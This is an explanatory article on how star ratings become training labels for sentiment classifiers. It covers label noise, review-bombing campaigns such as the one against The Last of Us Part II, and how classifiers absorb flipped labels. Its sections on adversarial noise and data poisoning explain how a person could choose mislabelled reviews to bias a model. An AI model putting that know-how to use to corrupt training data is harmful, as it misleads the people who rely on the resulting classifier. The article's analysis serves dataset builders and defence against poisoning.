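# Label noise and coordinated manipulation in training data for text classifiers

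## How do user ratings become training labels, and when is a label wrong?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate mail for an email, sport or business for a news story, and positive or negative for a product review. Sentiment analysis is the sorting of texts by the writer's attitude. Developers collect examples, each a text with its correct category, rather than writing the program's rules themselves. A training procedure then adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the examples. The category recorded for an example is its label.

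Labelling text by hand is slow and expensive, so many sentiment classifiers learn from online reviews, whose writers have usually given a score as well. Developers compute rating-derived labels from these scores, for instance "negative" for one or two stars. Anyone who can post a rating can therefore add to the training data. Some people select the wrong star rating by mistake, some are paid to write reviews, and some join a review bomb, a coordinated burst of extreme ratings on one item.

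Label noise is any difference between the recorded label and the label the task calls for, whatever its cause. Data poisoning is a narrower term for adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. Most people who join a review bomb presumably care about a film's public score and aren't trying to influence a classifier, so their ratings can damage training data without being data poisoning.

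### One review, from stars to prediction

Take an invented review of a desk lamp: "The hinge snapped after two days", one star. The developer's rule turns one star into "negative", which the computer stores as y = 0 (a positive label is y = 1). The simplest classifiers then reduce the text to a bag of words, a list x of word counts with the order thrown away. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built a baseline of this kind from the 50,000 most frequent words in each training set. The model holds one weight per word, in a list w, plus a constant b, and computes

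p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The result, p, is the estimated probability that the review is positive. After each example, training adjusts the weights of the words in that review in proportion to y − p, the label minus the estimate.

Suppose the half-trained model gives the lamp review p = 0.1. With the correct label, the gap is −0.1, and the weights of "hinge" and "snapped" fall slightly. If the customer had pressed five stars by accident, the gap would be +0.9, and the same weights would move nine times as far, in the wrong direction. An isolated mistake like this has little lasting effect if thousands of other reviews use the same words. The effect is greater for rare words, and product names are usually rare. Neural networks replace the word counts with representations they learn during training, but in the usual set-up the same gap between label and estimate determines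 the correction.

To test the classifier, the developer holds back some labelled reviews and counts how often its answers match their labels. On two-class Amazon reviews, Zhang and colleagues measured an error of 9.60 percent for the bag of words and 4.93 percent for their best network, which worked on single characters. The test labels also came from stars, so these figures measure agreement with the reviewers' ratings. If a reviewer pressed the wrong star, a classifier that gets the text right is still marked wrong.

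### Where the cut-offs fall

In *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) collected 50,000 reviews from the film site IMDB, where users score films from 1 to 10. They labelled reviews with scores of 4 or less as negative and those with 7 or more as positive, and left out the rest. The two classes are equal in size, and no film has more than 30 reviews. The training and test sets have 25,000 reviews each and no films in common. In an older benchmark of 2,000 film reviews, they had found that about half the reviews in each test portion had a counterpart in the training data with the same film and the same label. A classifier could do well on that benchmark by memorising that a certain character's name goes with the positive label.

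Keeping the films apart prevents a classifier from inflating its score that way. But because no test review concerns a film from the training half, the IMDB test cannot show whether a classifier has learned to rate reviews of a particular training film lower.

*Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), an early version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, describes in detail how Amazon ratings became labels. Zhang and colleagues labeled one- and two-star reviews negative and four- and five-star reviews positive. They dropped three-star reviews because some of their texts lean neither way; the paper cites earlier findings that human readers agree on the polarity of some texts only 60 to 80 percent of the time. They also removed duplicates and kept only texts of 100 to 1,014 characters. The percentages in this table are calculated from the paper's counts.

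| Stars | Reviews in the source data | Share of all reviews | Drawn for the two-class dataset | Drawn per 100 available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,746,559 | 7.9% | 1,275,000 (negative) | 46 |
| 2 | 1,791,219 | 5.2% | 725,000 (negative) | 40 |
| 3 | 2,892,566 | 8.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6,551,166 | 18.9% | 725,000 (positive) | 11 |
| 5 | 20,705,260 | 59.7% | 1,275,000 (positive) | 6 |

Positive reviews outnumber negative ones six to one on the site, so the builders had to take a far larger fraction of the negative ones to make the classes equal. As the last column shows, a one-star review, whether honest or hostile, was roughly seven to eight times as likely to enter the dataset as a five-star review. The figure is approximate because the length limits may not have affected every score equally.

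The Yelp rule is less clear. Zhang and colleagues list one- and two-star reviews as negative and three- and four-star reviews as positive, but don't mention five-star reviews. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentiment Classification on Business Reviews* (2017) takes this to mean that they dropped the five-star reviews. A misprint seems at least as likely, because they put five-star reviews in the positive class for Amazon. If the printed rule is accurate, a lukewarm three-star review is labeled positive in the Yelp dataset but left out of the Amazon dataset, even though no user made a mistake.

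Grouping ratings into coarse classes hides much of the disagreement about neighbouring scores. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict the exact number of stars, the lowest error rate was about 40 percent on Amazon and 38 percent on Yelp, compared with roughly 5 and 4 percent for the two-class versions. Similar reviews can have four or five stars, but both ratings get the same two-class label. At the boundary between classes, a one-star difference can still change the label.

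### Why ratings pile up at the ends

The Amazon counts follow what researchers call a J shape, with a small peak at one star, a dip, and then a rise to a much larger peak at five. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, looked for this shape in more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Most platforms had a heavy concentration of extreme scores, though the degree varied a lot and was related to how selective people were about what they reviewed.

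Two kinds of selection produce the J-shaped distribution of ratings. People mostly buy what they expect to like, which raises scores overall. Buyers with strong opinions are also more likely to write reviews, which leaves fewer scores in the middle. Schoenmueller and colleagues compared frequent and infrequent Yelp reviewers of the same restaurants. Infrequent reviewers gave one or five stars 57 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for frequent reviewers. In an experiment, people who had to review the last thing they had experienced gave less extreme scores than people who could choose what to review.

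The J-shaped distribution of ratings partly helps someone building a dataset, because few ratings fall in the ambiguous middle that the cut-offs discard. It also means that a one-star rating is not unusual. Honest reviewers often give extreme scores, so an extreme score is weak evidence of manipulation.

### The text and the product

A rating answers no single question. Bondi and Rossi, in *Online Reviews*, break the rating process down into experienced quality (which depends on the product itself, the seller's effort and the price), prior expectations, context, strategic distortion, personal taste, and selection into reviewing. A developer who turns the rating into a label has to decide what the label is supposed to be a label of. It could be the sentiment of the text, meaning what a careful reader would take the words to express. Or it could be the quality of the product. The two come apart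 easily. Suppose that the desk lamp is in fact a good lamp:

| Review text (invented) | Stars | Label | For the text's sentiment | For the lamp's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bright, steady, well made." | 5 | positive | right | right |
| "The courier left it in the rain and the box fell apart." | 1 | negative | right | wrong |
| "Ugly, and the manual is useless." | 5 | positive | wrong | right |
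| "Bright, steady, well made." | 1 | negative | wrong | wrong |

The customer in the third row likes the lamp because it works, but her review mentions only what irritated her. Her score is therefore a bad label for the text, even though it is sincere.

Martins, Vaz-de-Melo and Santos (2021), in *Why Do Document-Level Polarity Classifiers Fail?*, checked by hand how often text and score disagree in 800 film reviews from Metacritic, a site that collects reviews from professional critics and ordinary users. The sample held 200 positive and 200 negative reviews from each group. Two people read each text without its score, guessed whether the score was positive or negative, and noted whether they felt confident. A third reader stepped in when the two differed. A review counted as discrepant if the readers were confident but the score was the opposite of their guess, and as neutral if they were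 not confident.

Among the critics' reviews, 5.8 percent were discrepant and another 17.3 percent were neutral, compared with 1.3 and 7.8 percent among ordinary users' reviews. The critics' discrepancies were mostly positive reviews that read as negative (20 of 200), while only 3 of their 200 negative reviews read as positive. Martins and colleagues attribute this to critics who like a film but don't give it a perfect score, and then spend the review justifying the missing points. One of their examples, "Thoroughly predictable from start to finish," came with a positive score.

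These are small counts from one site. The 1.3 percent comes from five reviews out of 400, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 3 percent. The first two readers agreed on polarity 91 percent of the time, so some of the discrepancies may be the readers' own errors. The critics' texts were short extracts, averaging 26 words, that Metacritic took from longer reviews. Metacritic also tells users what each range of scores means, which should keep confusion low, and the researchers left out middling scores. The rate could well be higher for a shop that doesn't explain its star ratings, but this sample can't show whether it is. Because half the sample was positive by design, the critics' rate in a collection of mostly positive reviews would be closer to 10 percent than to 5.8.

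Other evidence that ratings and review text disagree is weaker. Martins and colleagues cite work on TripAdvisor in which ratings did not correlate strongly with the output of automatic sentiment tools, but errors by the tools would produce the same result. In *Detecting Liars and the Confused in Contradictory Online Reviews*, Perkins describes training a sentiment classifier on ratings and reviews for a company that handled local business data, then using it to find reviews that completely contradicted their ratings, often written by people who liked the business.

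Whether such reviews count as label noise is disputed, and the answer depends on what the classifier is meant to predict. Martins and colleagues assume that every Metacritic score reflects the reviewer's real opinion, so they treat the label as correct and class the review as a hard instance. In an earlier thesis on the same material, *On the Impact of Attribute Noise on Movie Review Polarity Classification*, Martins (2020) placed the fault in the text and called it attribute noise. That is consistent if the task is to predict the score, but if the task is to identify what the text expresses, the label is wrong even if the reviewer was sincere.

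The choice of label affects measured accuracy. Martins and colleagues tested BERT, a neural network pretrained on a large body of general text. BERT matched the score for 94 percent of the ordinary reviews, 76 percent of the neutral ones and 45 percent of the discrepant ones. On the other 55 percent of discrepant reviews, BERT agreed with the human readers, but these answers counted as errors.

### Kinds of label noise

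The effect of wrong labels depends on how they are distributed across the data, so researchers classify label noise by that distribution. Here, y is the label the task calls for and ỹ is the recorded label.

Symmetric noise flips every label with the same probability, P(ỹ ≠ y) = ρ, regardless of the text or class. A software fault that inverts the labels on 2 percent of rows at random would produce this kind of noise. It would be as likely to label "Warm light, no flicker" negative as to label "It buzzes all evening" positive.

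Class-conditional noise has two probabilities of a wrong label, one for truly positive reviews and one for truly negative ones. If a review form opens with five stars already filled in, a careless customer who writes "The switch failed in a week" leaves the stars alone, and the review becomes a positive example. Careless happy customers also leave the five stars, but their reviews are labeled correctly. The Metacritic critics show a similar imbalance if the target is the sentiment of the text.

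In feature-dependent noise, the probability ρ(x, y) that a label is wrong varies with the text itself. The critics' habit of giving positive scores with complaining texts fits this type even better, because it occurs with films by celebrated directors. For example, Martins and colleagues list "Figgis's film doesn't match its reach", which has a positive score and names a director. If texts that name certain people are mislabeled more often than others, a classifier can learn to treat those names as evidence for the wrong label.

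Adversarial noise has no fixed probability, because a person chooses the errors. For example, someone might target a single lamp by giving one star to a review of it that reads "I have bought three of these and love them all". In the finished dataset, this can look just like feature-dependent noise on texts that name the lamp. But the person can choose the most harmful errors, so an analyst has to ask how many labels that person controls and assume they are placed where they do the most damage.

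Experiments on adversarial noise also differ in what they let the attacker do. In label flipping, the attacker changes labels but not texts. A user of a review site usually cannot change other people's ratings and can only add new reviews, choosing both the text and the rating. If a film has 80 positive and 20 negative reviews, flipping 30 of the positive labels makes the split 50 to 50. Adding 30 negative reviews makes it 80 to 50, and it would take 60 to even the counts. A result for 30 percent flipped labels is therefore weak direct evidence about a site where hostile users make up 30 percent of the reviewers.

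### Hostile reviews that match their score, and hostile reviews that do not

A hostile rating can come with text that matches it. Suppose someone gives a film one star and writes, "*The Salt Road* is the worst film of the year." The label "negative" correctly describes that text, even if the writer never saw the film. The label can be wrong only if it is used to describe the film's quality.

In other cases, the text doesn't match the score. The writer gives one star but leaves the text empty, writes something neutral ("Saw *The Salt Road* on Friday"), or pastes in praise. The label is then wrong for the text as well.

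The update rule from the lamp example suggests how the harm differs. In the agreeing review, "worst" already pulls the estimate close to zero, so the gap is small and each review changes the weights only slightly. But a few hundred small changes can add up, because honest reviews of other films never mention *The Salt Road* and so do little to push the title's weight back up. The classifier still handles ordinary words correctly.

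A favourable text with one star produces a gap of nearly −1. Training on it lowers the weights of the title and of words like "beautiful", and the weights of those words matter for every other film. Thousands of honest reviews will raise the weight of "beautiful" again, at least while the hostile ones are few. With a neutral text, the gap is around −0.5, and the title's weight changes most because the title is almost the only distinctive word. An empty text has no words, so it shifts only the constant b if it is used in training at all. The 100-character minimum in the Amazon dataset would have removed it.

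A developer can find conflicting reviews by comparing each label with what the text appears to express, then drop or relabel the ones that clash. This comparison can't catch a hostile review whose label matches its text. Any evidence against such a review lies outside the text, in the dates, the accounts and the number of similar ratings on one item. A cap such as the 30 reviews per film in the IMDB dataset limits how much any one film's reviews can influence the classifier, but if half of a film's reviews are hostile, about half of a random 30 will be hostile too. Relabelling these reviews makes matters worse, even when the developer knows that a campaign took place, because changing their one-star labels to "positive" attaches that label to text that calls the film the worst of the year.

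## What do coordinated rating campaigns look like, and how much of them reaches the data?

A coordinated campaign is a set of ratings posted with a shared aim, either by many people or by one person using many accounts. The best-measured example is the review bomb of *The Last of Us Part II*, a horror game that Sony released on 19 June 2020. Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021), in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, collected the game's user reviews from Metacritic and examined when they arrived, what they were about and which accounts posted them.

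### The Last of Us Part II

Trailers and advertising had revealed part of the game before its release, and some players were already angry about its two female leads, one of them a bodybuilder, and its LGBTQ romance, which they saw as politics forced into a horror game. Some also believed that professional game critics were dishonest. Press reports cited by Cantone and colleagues say that a group of users planned the campaign in advance, probably on the anonymous message board 4chan or a similar site. Cantone and colleagues' own data show that the hostile reviews came in a burst, but not which reviewers had agreed on what.

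Metacritic users score games from 0 to 10, and the site displays the average as the User Score. The game's User Score was below 5 during the first days and had settled at 5.7 after 40 days, which is low for a site where about 7 is normal.

On 1 August 2020 the researchers copied 65,466 reviews from the game's public page. Each had a username, a date, a score and a text of at least 75 characters, the minimum Metacritic required. Users could also leave a score without text, but the site doesn't publish those scores individually, so they can lower the User Score without entering a text dataset.

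The main analysis covers the 51,120 reviews in English. Their average score was 5.0, compared with 6.1 for the Spanish reviews and 7.3 for the Portuguese ones, so an English dataset would be more negative about the game than a Portuguese one. This table groups the English scores and shows the label each would get under the rule Maas and colleagues used for IMDB.

| Score | English reviews | Share | Label under the IMDB rule |
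|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 18,892 | 37.0% | negative |
| 2–4 | 7,110 | 13.9% | negative |
| 5–6 | 2,119 | 4.1% | left out |
| 7–9 | 5,881 | 11.5% | positive |
| 10 | 17,118 | 33.5% | positive |

About 70 percent of the scores were 0, 1 or 10, a sharper split than the usual pattern that Schoenmueller and colleagues had described.

Very low scores dominated the first four to six days, followed by a wave of very high scores spread more evenly over the next weeks. Based on the paper's counts, reviews posted in the first four days averaged about 3.7, and those posted from 28 June onwards averaged about 6.5. Many of the later reviewers were reacting to the earlier ones. Some wrote that they were giving a 10 to balance out an unfair User Score, and a few admitted that they didn't think the game deserved a 10 on its technical merits.

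To see what people were arguing about, the researchers searched the texts for four lists of keywords. One review could match several lists.

| Theme | Reviews | Average score | Share scoring 10 | Share scoring 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7,126 | 3.05 | 15% | 55% |
| LGBTQ terms, including slurs | 5,039 | 4.20 | 24% | 43% |
| Other people's opinions | 20,060 | 5.93 | 39% | 27% |
| Technical features, plot and characters | 36,547 | 5.06 | 30% | 34% |

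The third theme is what Cantone and colleagues call a meta-opinion, a review written to support or rebut what someone else thinks of the game. They found that 47 percent of reviews scoring 7 or more matched the word list for this theme, compared with 32 percent of those scoring 5 or less. The list includes everyday words such as "user" and "comment", so it probably catches some reviews that aren't about other people's opinions. Still, the difference fits the idea that the wave of favourable reviews was largely a reply to other people's opinions of the game.

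The evidence that ideology drove the hostile wave is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only about a quarter of the reviews scoring 5 or less contained a political or LGBTQ keyword. The researchers suggest that some of the other reviewers may have hidden their motives behind complaints about the plot, but word counts can't distinguish them from people who played the game and hated the plot.

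### Mostly real people, as far as anyone can tell

When the researchers checked the accounts again in January 2021, 79 percent of the English-language reviewers had never reviewed anything else on Metacritic. These single-review accounts could be sock puppets, meaning fake accounts that one person controls, but they could also belong to newcomers who came because the game was in the news.

Cantone and colleagues found that one-review accounts gave slightly higher scores than experienced ones, averaging 5.15 against 4.63. One would expect the opposite if the hostile side had relied on throwaway accounts. The researchers also searched for crude signs of fakery, such as near-identical usernames or texts and long strings of repeated characters, and found 1,722 very suspicious reviews, or 3.4 percent of the English total.

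The data contain no sign of mass fakery, but neither result rules it out. The comparison of averages would come out the same way if both sides had used fake accounts. The share of experienced reviewers was lowest among those who gave a 10, and it fell further in the later weeks. The researchers suggest that this could reflect real interest from new people, sock puppets, or a promotional campaign. As for the 1,722, a careful fake would have passed these checks, an excited but real reviewer might have failed them, and Metacritic may have deleted the worst offenders before August.

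### One game as training data

If a developer had copied the game's page that August and applied the IMDB rule to the English reviews, they would have collected 49,001 labelled texts about a single game, almost as many as the IMDB dataset holds for all its films. The class counts would not have looked suspicious, because 26,002 negatives and 22,999 positives are roughly balanced.

A 10 partly offsets a 0 in a displayed average, but a training set keeps both reviews, each with its own label. The counter-wave therefore adds errors in the other direction rather than correcting those from the first wave. The balance of labels also depends on when the reviews are collected. A developer who collected them after four days would have mostly negative labels for this game, while one who started collecting at the end of June would have mostly positive ones.

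A 0 from someone who never played the game is an unreliable label for its quality, and so is a 10 from someone who says the game deserves a lower score. Nobody knows how many of either there are. Most of the angry zeros are probably correct labels for the text's sentiment, and the doubtful cases include tens whose text is mainly insults aimed at the people who gave zeros. For both quality and sentiment, the label noise is feature-dependent, because the errors concentrate in texts that mention one game and its characters.

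Removing fake accounts would help little here. If the researchers' count is roughly right, deleting all 1,722 suspicious reviews would still leave more than 96 percent of the data. Dropping every account with no other review would remove 79 percent of the data, including reviews by honest first-time reviewers on both sides.

Review-bombed games are common enough to matter in public data. Coronado-Blázquez (2024), in *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings*, started from a downloadable Metacritic dataset of 513,250 ratings. He marked a PC game as probably bombed if the critics' average was at least 4 points above the users' average on a ten-point scale. This identified 68 games with 52,863 English user reviews, or 777 per game, compared with about 80 per game for the other 5,152 titles. By these figures, 1.3 percent of the games received roughly 11 percent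 of the English user reviews.

A gap of 4 points can arise without a campaign, because critics and players may disagree, or a game may work well for critics but crash for everyone else in its first week. The criterion also misses campaigns that moved the average less. Some reviewers, however, state their purpose openly. One wrote, "I'm just here to help that score get lower". That sentence gives no opinion of the game, but the label derived from the rating would still be "negative".

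The motives differed from those in the *Last of Us* case. Coronado-Blázquez found that the words most typical of the lowest ratings for these PC games included company names, complaints about money and refunds, and disappointment with remakes of old favourites, but no political or LGBTQ terms.

### One person with many accounts

In February 2020 the User Score of *Kunai*, a game by the small studio TurtleBlaze, fell from 8.1 to 1.7 within a day. One person had caused the drop by registering many accounts with new email addresses, apparently to show that one person could do it.

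In the same month someone did this to *AI: The Somnium Files*. They first claimed to be exposing the weakness of Metacritic's system, but later admitted being upset about how the game's writers had treated a character. Before anyone knew the cause, the game's director, Kotaro Uchikoshi, asked fans for help on social media, and they posted favourable reviews to offset the hostile ones. Metacritic then deleted the hostile reviews and left the favourable ones. For a while the game was the site's top-rated Nintendo Switch title of all time.

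These campaigns differ from the *Last of Us* case in how many people are behind the labels. Twenty thousand hostile reviews from twenty thousand people at least record what those people wanted to express, while several hundred from one person repeat a single opinion. Small items are also far easier to swamp, because one determined person can outnumber a game's few dozen honest reviews in an afternoon.

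The Somnium case also shows that a clean-up can make a dataset worse in one respect. Anyone who copied the page after the deletion got labels biased towards praise, with no explanation left on the page.

### Praise, payment and extortion

Campaigns can be favourable from the start. After the fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019, Ubisoft gave away *Assassin's Creed Unity*, a 2014 game that contains a detailed model of the cathedral. Steam users posted large numbers of positive reviews, many thanking the company for the gift. In May 2024, players praised older games by Tango Gameworks to protest against Microsoft's closure of the studio. The text and the label agree in such reviews, but the praise is a response to the giveaway or the closure, so it would mislead someone trying to learn which games are good.

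*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers who recruit people on Facebook and other platforms to write five-star reviews on Amazon and Google Maps in exchange for free products or a commission. Specialised websites run similar operations with people or bots. Paid reviewers have an incentive to write text that matches the five-star rating. Their reviews are also likely to be spread thinly over many products and months, without the sudden burst that reveals a review bomb.

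A US Federal Trade Commission rule against fake reviews took effect in October 2024, with civil penalties of up to $50,000 for knowing violators, according to Trustpilot's chief executive in Fortune (2024). The rule targets the trade in reviews and does little about thousands of unpaid people who sincerely want to give a game a zero.

Extortionists post fake one-star reviews of a business and demand money to take them down. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026), a post by a Google product manager, lists this among the newer scams that Google's systems now try to stop before the reviews appear. The reviews carry negative labels even though the reviewer has no opinion of the business, and they may disappear if the owner pays.

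### Deleted, delayed or only left out of the score

Platforms can respond to a campaign in several ways, most of which aim to protect the score that customers see. Someone building a dataset needs to know whether the response leaves the reviews available to copy.

Since March 2019, Valve, which runs the PC games shop Steam, has looked for sudden spikes of negative reviews. If it concludes that a spike comes from an off-topic campaign, it flags the period and leaves all reviews from that period, positive or negative, out of the displayed score. It did this 44 times in 2019. The texts and their recommendations stay on the game's page, so a program that copies reviews from Steam will collect them unless its author also looks up the flagged dates and removes the reviews from those dates. This also discards honest reviews from the same days.

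Rotten Tomatoes, a film site, tries to screen audience reviews when they are submitted. In 2019 it stopped accepting them before a film's release and began checking with cinema chains and the ticket seller Fandango that reviewers had bought tickets. By some accounts it accepts only confirmed viewers. However, its audience pages have also offered a view that includes unverified ratings, and to that extent the check keeps those ratings out of the headline score but not out of the data. Buying a ticket also doesn't make a review sincere, though it does mean that a campaign has to pay for a ticket for each account.

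After the *Last of Us* case, Metacritic began to hold back user reviews of new games, with a message asking people to spend some time playing first. The delay is usually given as 36 hours, though Coronado-Blázquez gives 48. Metacritic doesn't delete anything under this policy, and a reviewer who waits can post the same text on the third day. In the *Last of Us* case, about 10,000 English reviews arrived in the first two days, but the hostile wave lasted four to six days, so the delay would have covered only its beginning. *What Makes a Game High-rated?* (2021), a study of commercial success in games, used critics' scores as its main measure on the grounds that the waiting period could not fully prevent review bombing.

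Metacritic also sometimes deletes reviews. In December 2019 it removed more than 6,000 negative ratings of the game *Death Stranding*. Only a dataset copied before the removal could include any that came with text.

Google blocks or deletes far more reviews. According to Samantaray, it blocked or removed over 292 million reviews on Google Maps in 2025 for breaking its rules, and published more than a billion. The total blocked or removed was 95 million in 2021, according to Google's *How we kept information on Maps reliable in 2021*, and 240 million in 2024. Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* adds that the company removed the "vast majority" of the 2024 total before anyone saw them, so scrapers could not collect those reviews. When Google detects a spike of spam on one business, it now pauses new reviews there and displays a notice.

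Some reviews appear and later vanish. Reviewflowz, a company that sells review-management software, checked 9,048 business profiles on Google Maps every day from 11 to 24 August 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*, reports that about 2% of new reviews disappeared within a week. Losses were most common among one-star reviews, reviews by first-time posters and those on profiles with nearly perfect ratings. Over the two weeks, the main sample of 4.59 million mostly older reviews lost 3,022, or fewer than 1 in 1,000. A dataset that copies reviews within hours of their posting will therefore include some that a dataset made a month later would miss.

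The study can't show how many of the deleted reviews were fake, and people also delete their own. Its main figures exclude six brands that had mass removals, which accounted for about a third of all deletions. Excluding them makes sense for describing an ordinary business, but it omits the events most likely to resemble a coordinated campaign.

Trustpilot (2026), a review site for businesses, announced that it had removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11 percent of the 70 million submitted. The year before, it removed 4.5 million, or 7 percent. Software made 91 percent of the 2025 removals, and a team of over 200 specialists made the rest. The headline numbers don't separate reviews that Trustpilot stopped before publication from those that were public for a while.

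| Platform | Measure | What happens to the review | What a later copy of the site contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Flags a period as off-topic | Stays on the page but doesn't count towards the score | Everything, including the campaign |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Checks for a ticket | Counts as verified only with proof of purchase | Unverified ratings too, if the copy includes them |
| Metacritic | Delays posting after release | Appears later | Everything posted after the delay |
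| Metacritic | Removes some campaigns | Disappears | What survived, including any counter-wave |
| Google Maps | Blocks or removes | Mostly never appears, sometimes disappears within days | What got past the checks |
| Trustpilot | Removes | Disappears | What got past the checks |

The companies report the removal figures themselves, and the figures cover only the fakes they caught. Trustpilot attributes its rise from 7 to 11 percent to growth and better detection, so the rise doesn't show that fakes became more common, or how many remain. Outside tests suggest that some fakes do get through. Which?, a British consumer organisation, planted fake reviews and got them past Facebook, Google and Trustpilot. Its investigators also found a business with a Trustpilot warning for misleading behaviour and an average of 4.9 stars from 974 reviews. First-time reviewers had left 91 percent of its five-star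 ratings. Trustpilot told Which? that it had since removed suspected fakes from the businesses involved.

One-time reviewers wrote 79 percent of the *Last of Us* reviews, apparently without mass fakery, so the 91 percent share is not proof by itself. It is still unusual for Trustpilot, where about 23 million of the 70 million reviews submitted in 2025 were the reviewer's first. Whether a pattern is suspicious depends on the site and the occasion.

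### Protest or manipulation?

Few people defend sock puppets or paid praise. The disagreement is about sincere people who give a product a low rating to protest something unrelated to it or only loosely related.

Platforms mostly treat such ratings as misuse, mainly because a score should help the next customer judge the business. When people flooded the Yelp page of a New Jersey restaurant because the owners' family included a bombing suspect, Yelp removed the reviews that weren't based on a visit. Google's rules, as quoted in Android Authority's *Google Maps taps Gemini to crack down on political vandalism* (2026), go further and forbid "content which contains general, political, or social commentary or personal rants", whether or not the writer has been to the place. The second reason is the harm to businesses. Google said that in 2021 it put protections on more than 100,000 businesses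 after detecting suspicious activity and attempts at abuse, and that fake reviews meant to hurt local businesses often followed public attention to "differences in opinions".

Cantone and colleagues reply that this approach groups moral criticism with spam. In their view, a review page is also a public space where people may reasonably judge a company's conduct as well as its product. They add that the press has usually noticed the campaign by the time a platform acts, so the deletion looks like proof that the platform has taken sides. Coronado-Blázquez makes the same point about games and suggests that studios could learn from the complaints.

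It is also hard to distinguish manipulation from sincere criticism. In the *Last of Us* data, reviews that combined moral and technical arguments were among the richest in vocabulary. A rule against moral criticism would penalise people who had explained their views carefully, and campaigners could evade it by complaining only about the graphics.

Many protests concern things that a customer would want to know. When Blizzard's agreement with its Chinese partner NetEase ended, players in China lost access to their accounts. Chinese-language reviews, 97 percent of them negative, came to make up two thirds of the reviews of *Overwatch 2* on Metacritic. These reviews can be seen as a protest against a business decision, but for Chinese players, a game that no longer works also has a more serious defect than a weak plot. According to Google, people used its reviews during the pandemic to find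 out which health rules a restaurant enforced. Opponents of vaccination also used reviews to attack restaurants for enforcing those rules. An angry review by someone turned away at the door could be useful information for customers or part of such an attack.

The platforms' case would be stronger if they applied the rule evenly, since gratitude for a free game is as irrelevant to an accurate score as anger about a business deal. The praise for *Assassin's Creed Unity* after the fire triggered Valve's safeguards, but Valve chose not to exclude it because the effect was meant to be positive.

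Even so, the critics' argument supports letting people post a protest more than it supports averaging the protest into a score. Steam's approach meets much of the objection, since the reviews stay public and only the score changes. Cantone and colleagues propose two other remedies. Users could rate a game both before and after its release, so that the site can separate expectation from experience. Experienced users could also act as jurors on reviews chosen by the platform, and their verdicts would determine how much each review counts. The paper reports no trial of either proposal.

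The remedies that preserve the most dissent also leave the most campaign material for a scraper to collect. Valve avoided judging the review texts themselves, so a developer who copies Steam reviews has to do so. If the classifier is meant to rate products, the developer must decide whether a locked account or a broken promise counts as part of the product, because no platform's moderation policy settles that.

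## How much accidental label error can a text classifier absorb?

A classifier can absorb many accidental label errors if they fall at random, but far fewer if most of them assign the same wrong label or occur in one kind of text.

### Random flips

In a large group of reviews with nearly the same wording, let p be the share whose correct label is positive. If every recorded label is correct, a well-trained classifier will estimate a probability close to p that such a review is positive, and will predict "positive" when p is above one half.

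Now let symmetric noise flip each label with probability r. A text can end up with a positive label in two ways. Either its correct label is positive and survives, which has probability (1 − r)p, or its correct label is negative and flips, which has probability r(1 − p). The observed share of positives is therefore

p̃ = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = (1 − 2r)p + r.

With p = 0.9 and r = 0.2, this gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. The classifier becomes less confident, but its answer is still "positive". Subtracting one half from both sides shows that the same holds for every text:

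p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½).

If r is below ½, the factor 1 − 2r is positive, so p̃ and p lie on the same side of ½. At r = ½ the labels contain no information, and above ½ the classifier learns the opposite of the right answer.

This argument assumes unlimited data. With a limited number of reviews, flips make the majority label harder to detect because they shrink the distance between the observed share and one half. The sampling error of a share falls with the square root of the number of examples, so at 20 percent flips, where the distance is 0.6 times as large, detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many examples (1/0.6²). At 40 percent flips the multiple is 25, and at 45 percent it is 100. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, proved that the same factor applies to a learner that picks the best rule from a finite list. The number of examples sufficient for a given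 accuracy grows with 1/(1 − 2r)², where r is the fraction of labels flipped.

### Errors in one direction

Suppose instead that 40 percent of positive texts get a negative label, while negative texts keep theirs. If p is the true share of positives among similar texts, the observed share is 0.6p, which exceeds one half only if p is above 0.83. The classifier therefore learns to label every text with p between 0.5 and 0.83 as negative.

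If the two classes are equally large, 40 percent of the positive texts is 20 percent of all texts, so this dataset has as many wrong labels as the one with random flips at r = 0.2. Both kinds of noise multiply p by 0.6, but random flips also add 0.2 because some negative texts get a positive label. That addition keeps the dividing line at one half.

| Correct share of positives | Observed share, 20% of all labels flipped at random | Observed share, 40% of positive texts labelled negative |
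|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | **0.48** |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | **0.36** |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The figures in bold show where the classifier's answer changes. How much accuracy it loses depends on how many texts fall in that range. "Broke on the first day" is almost always negative and "I love this lamp" is almost always positive, so the classifier's answer doesn't change for either. The errors come from lukewarm texts such as "Bright enough, though the switch feels cheap".

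A developer who knew the flip rates could lower the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3, or correct for the rates during training. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) proved that such a correction works for class-conditional noise, though it again requires more data. The error term in the paper's guarantee grows with 1/(1 − a − b), where a and b are the flip rates of the two classes. For a = 0.4 and b = 0, the denominator is 0.6, the same as for 20 percent random flips. One-sided errors therefore need not require more data than random ones, but the developer has to know about them.

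### Common patterns first, individual errors later

In the cases so far, correct labels on similar texts have outnumbered the wrong ones, and averaging over them has cancelled the errors. A large neural network has enough adjustable weights that it can instead fit every training text separately, including the texts with wrong labels.

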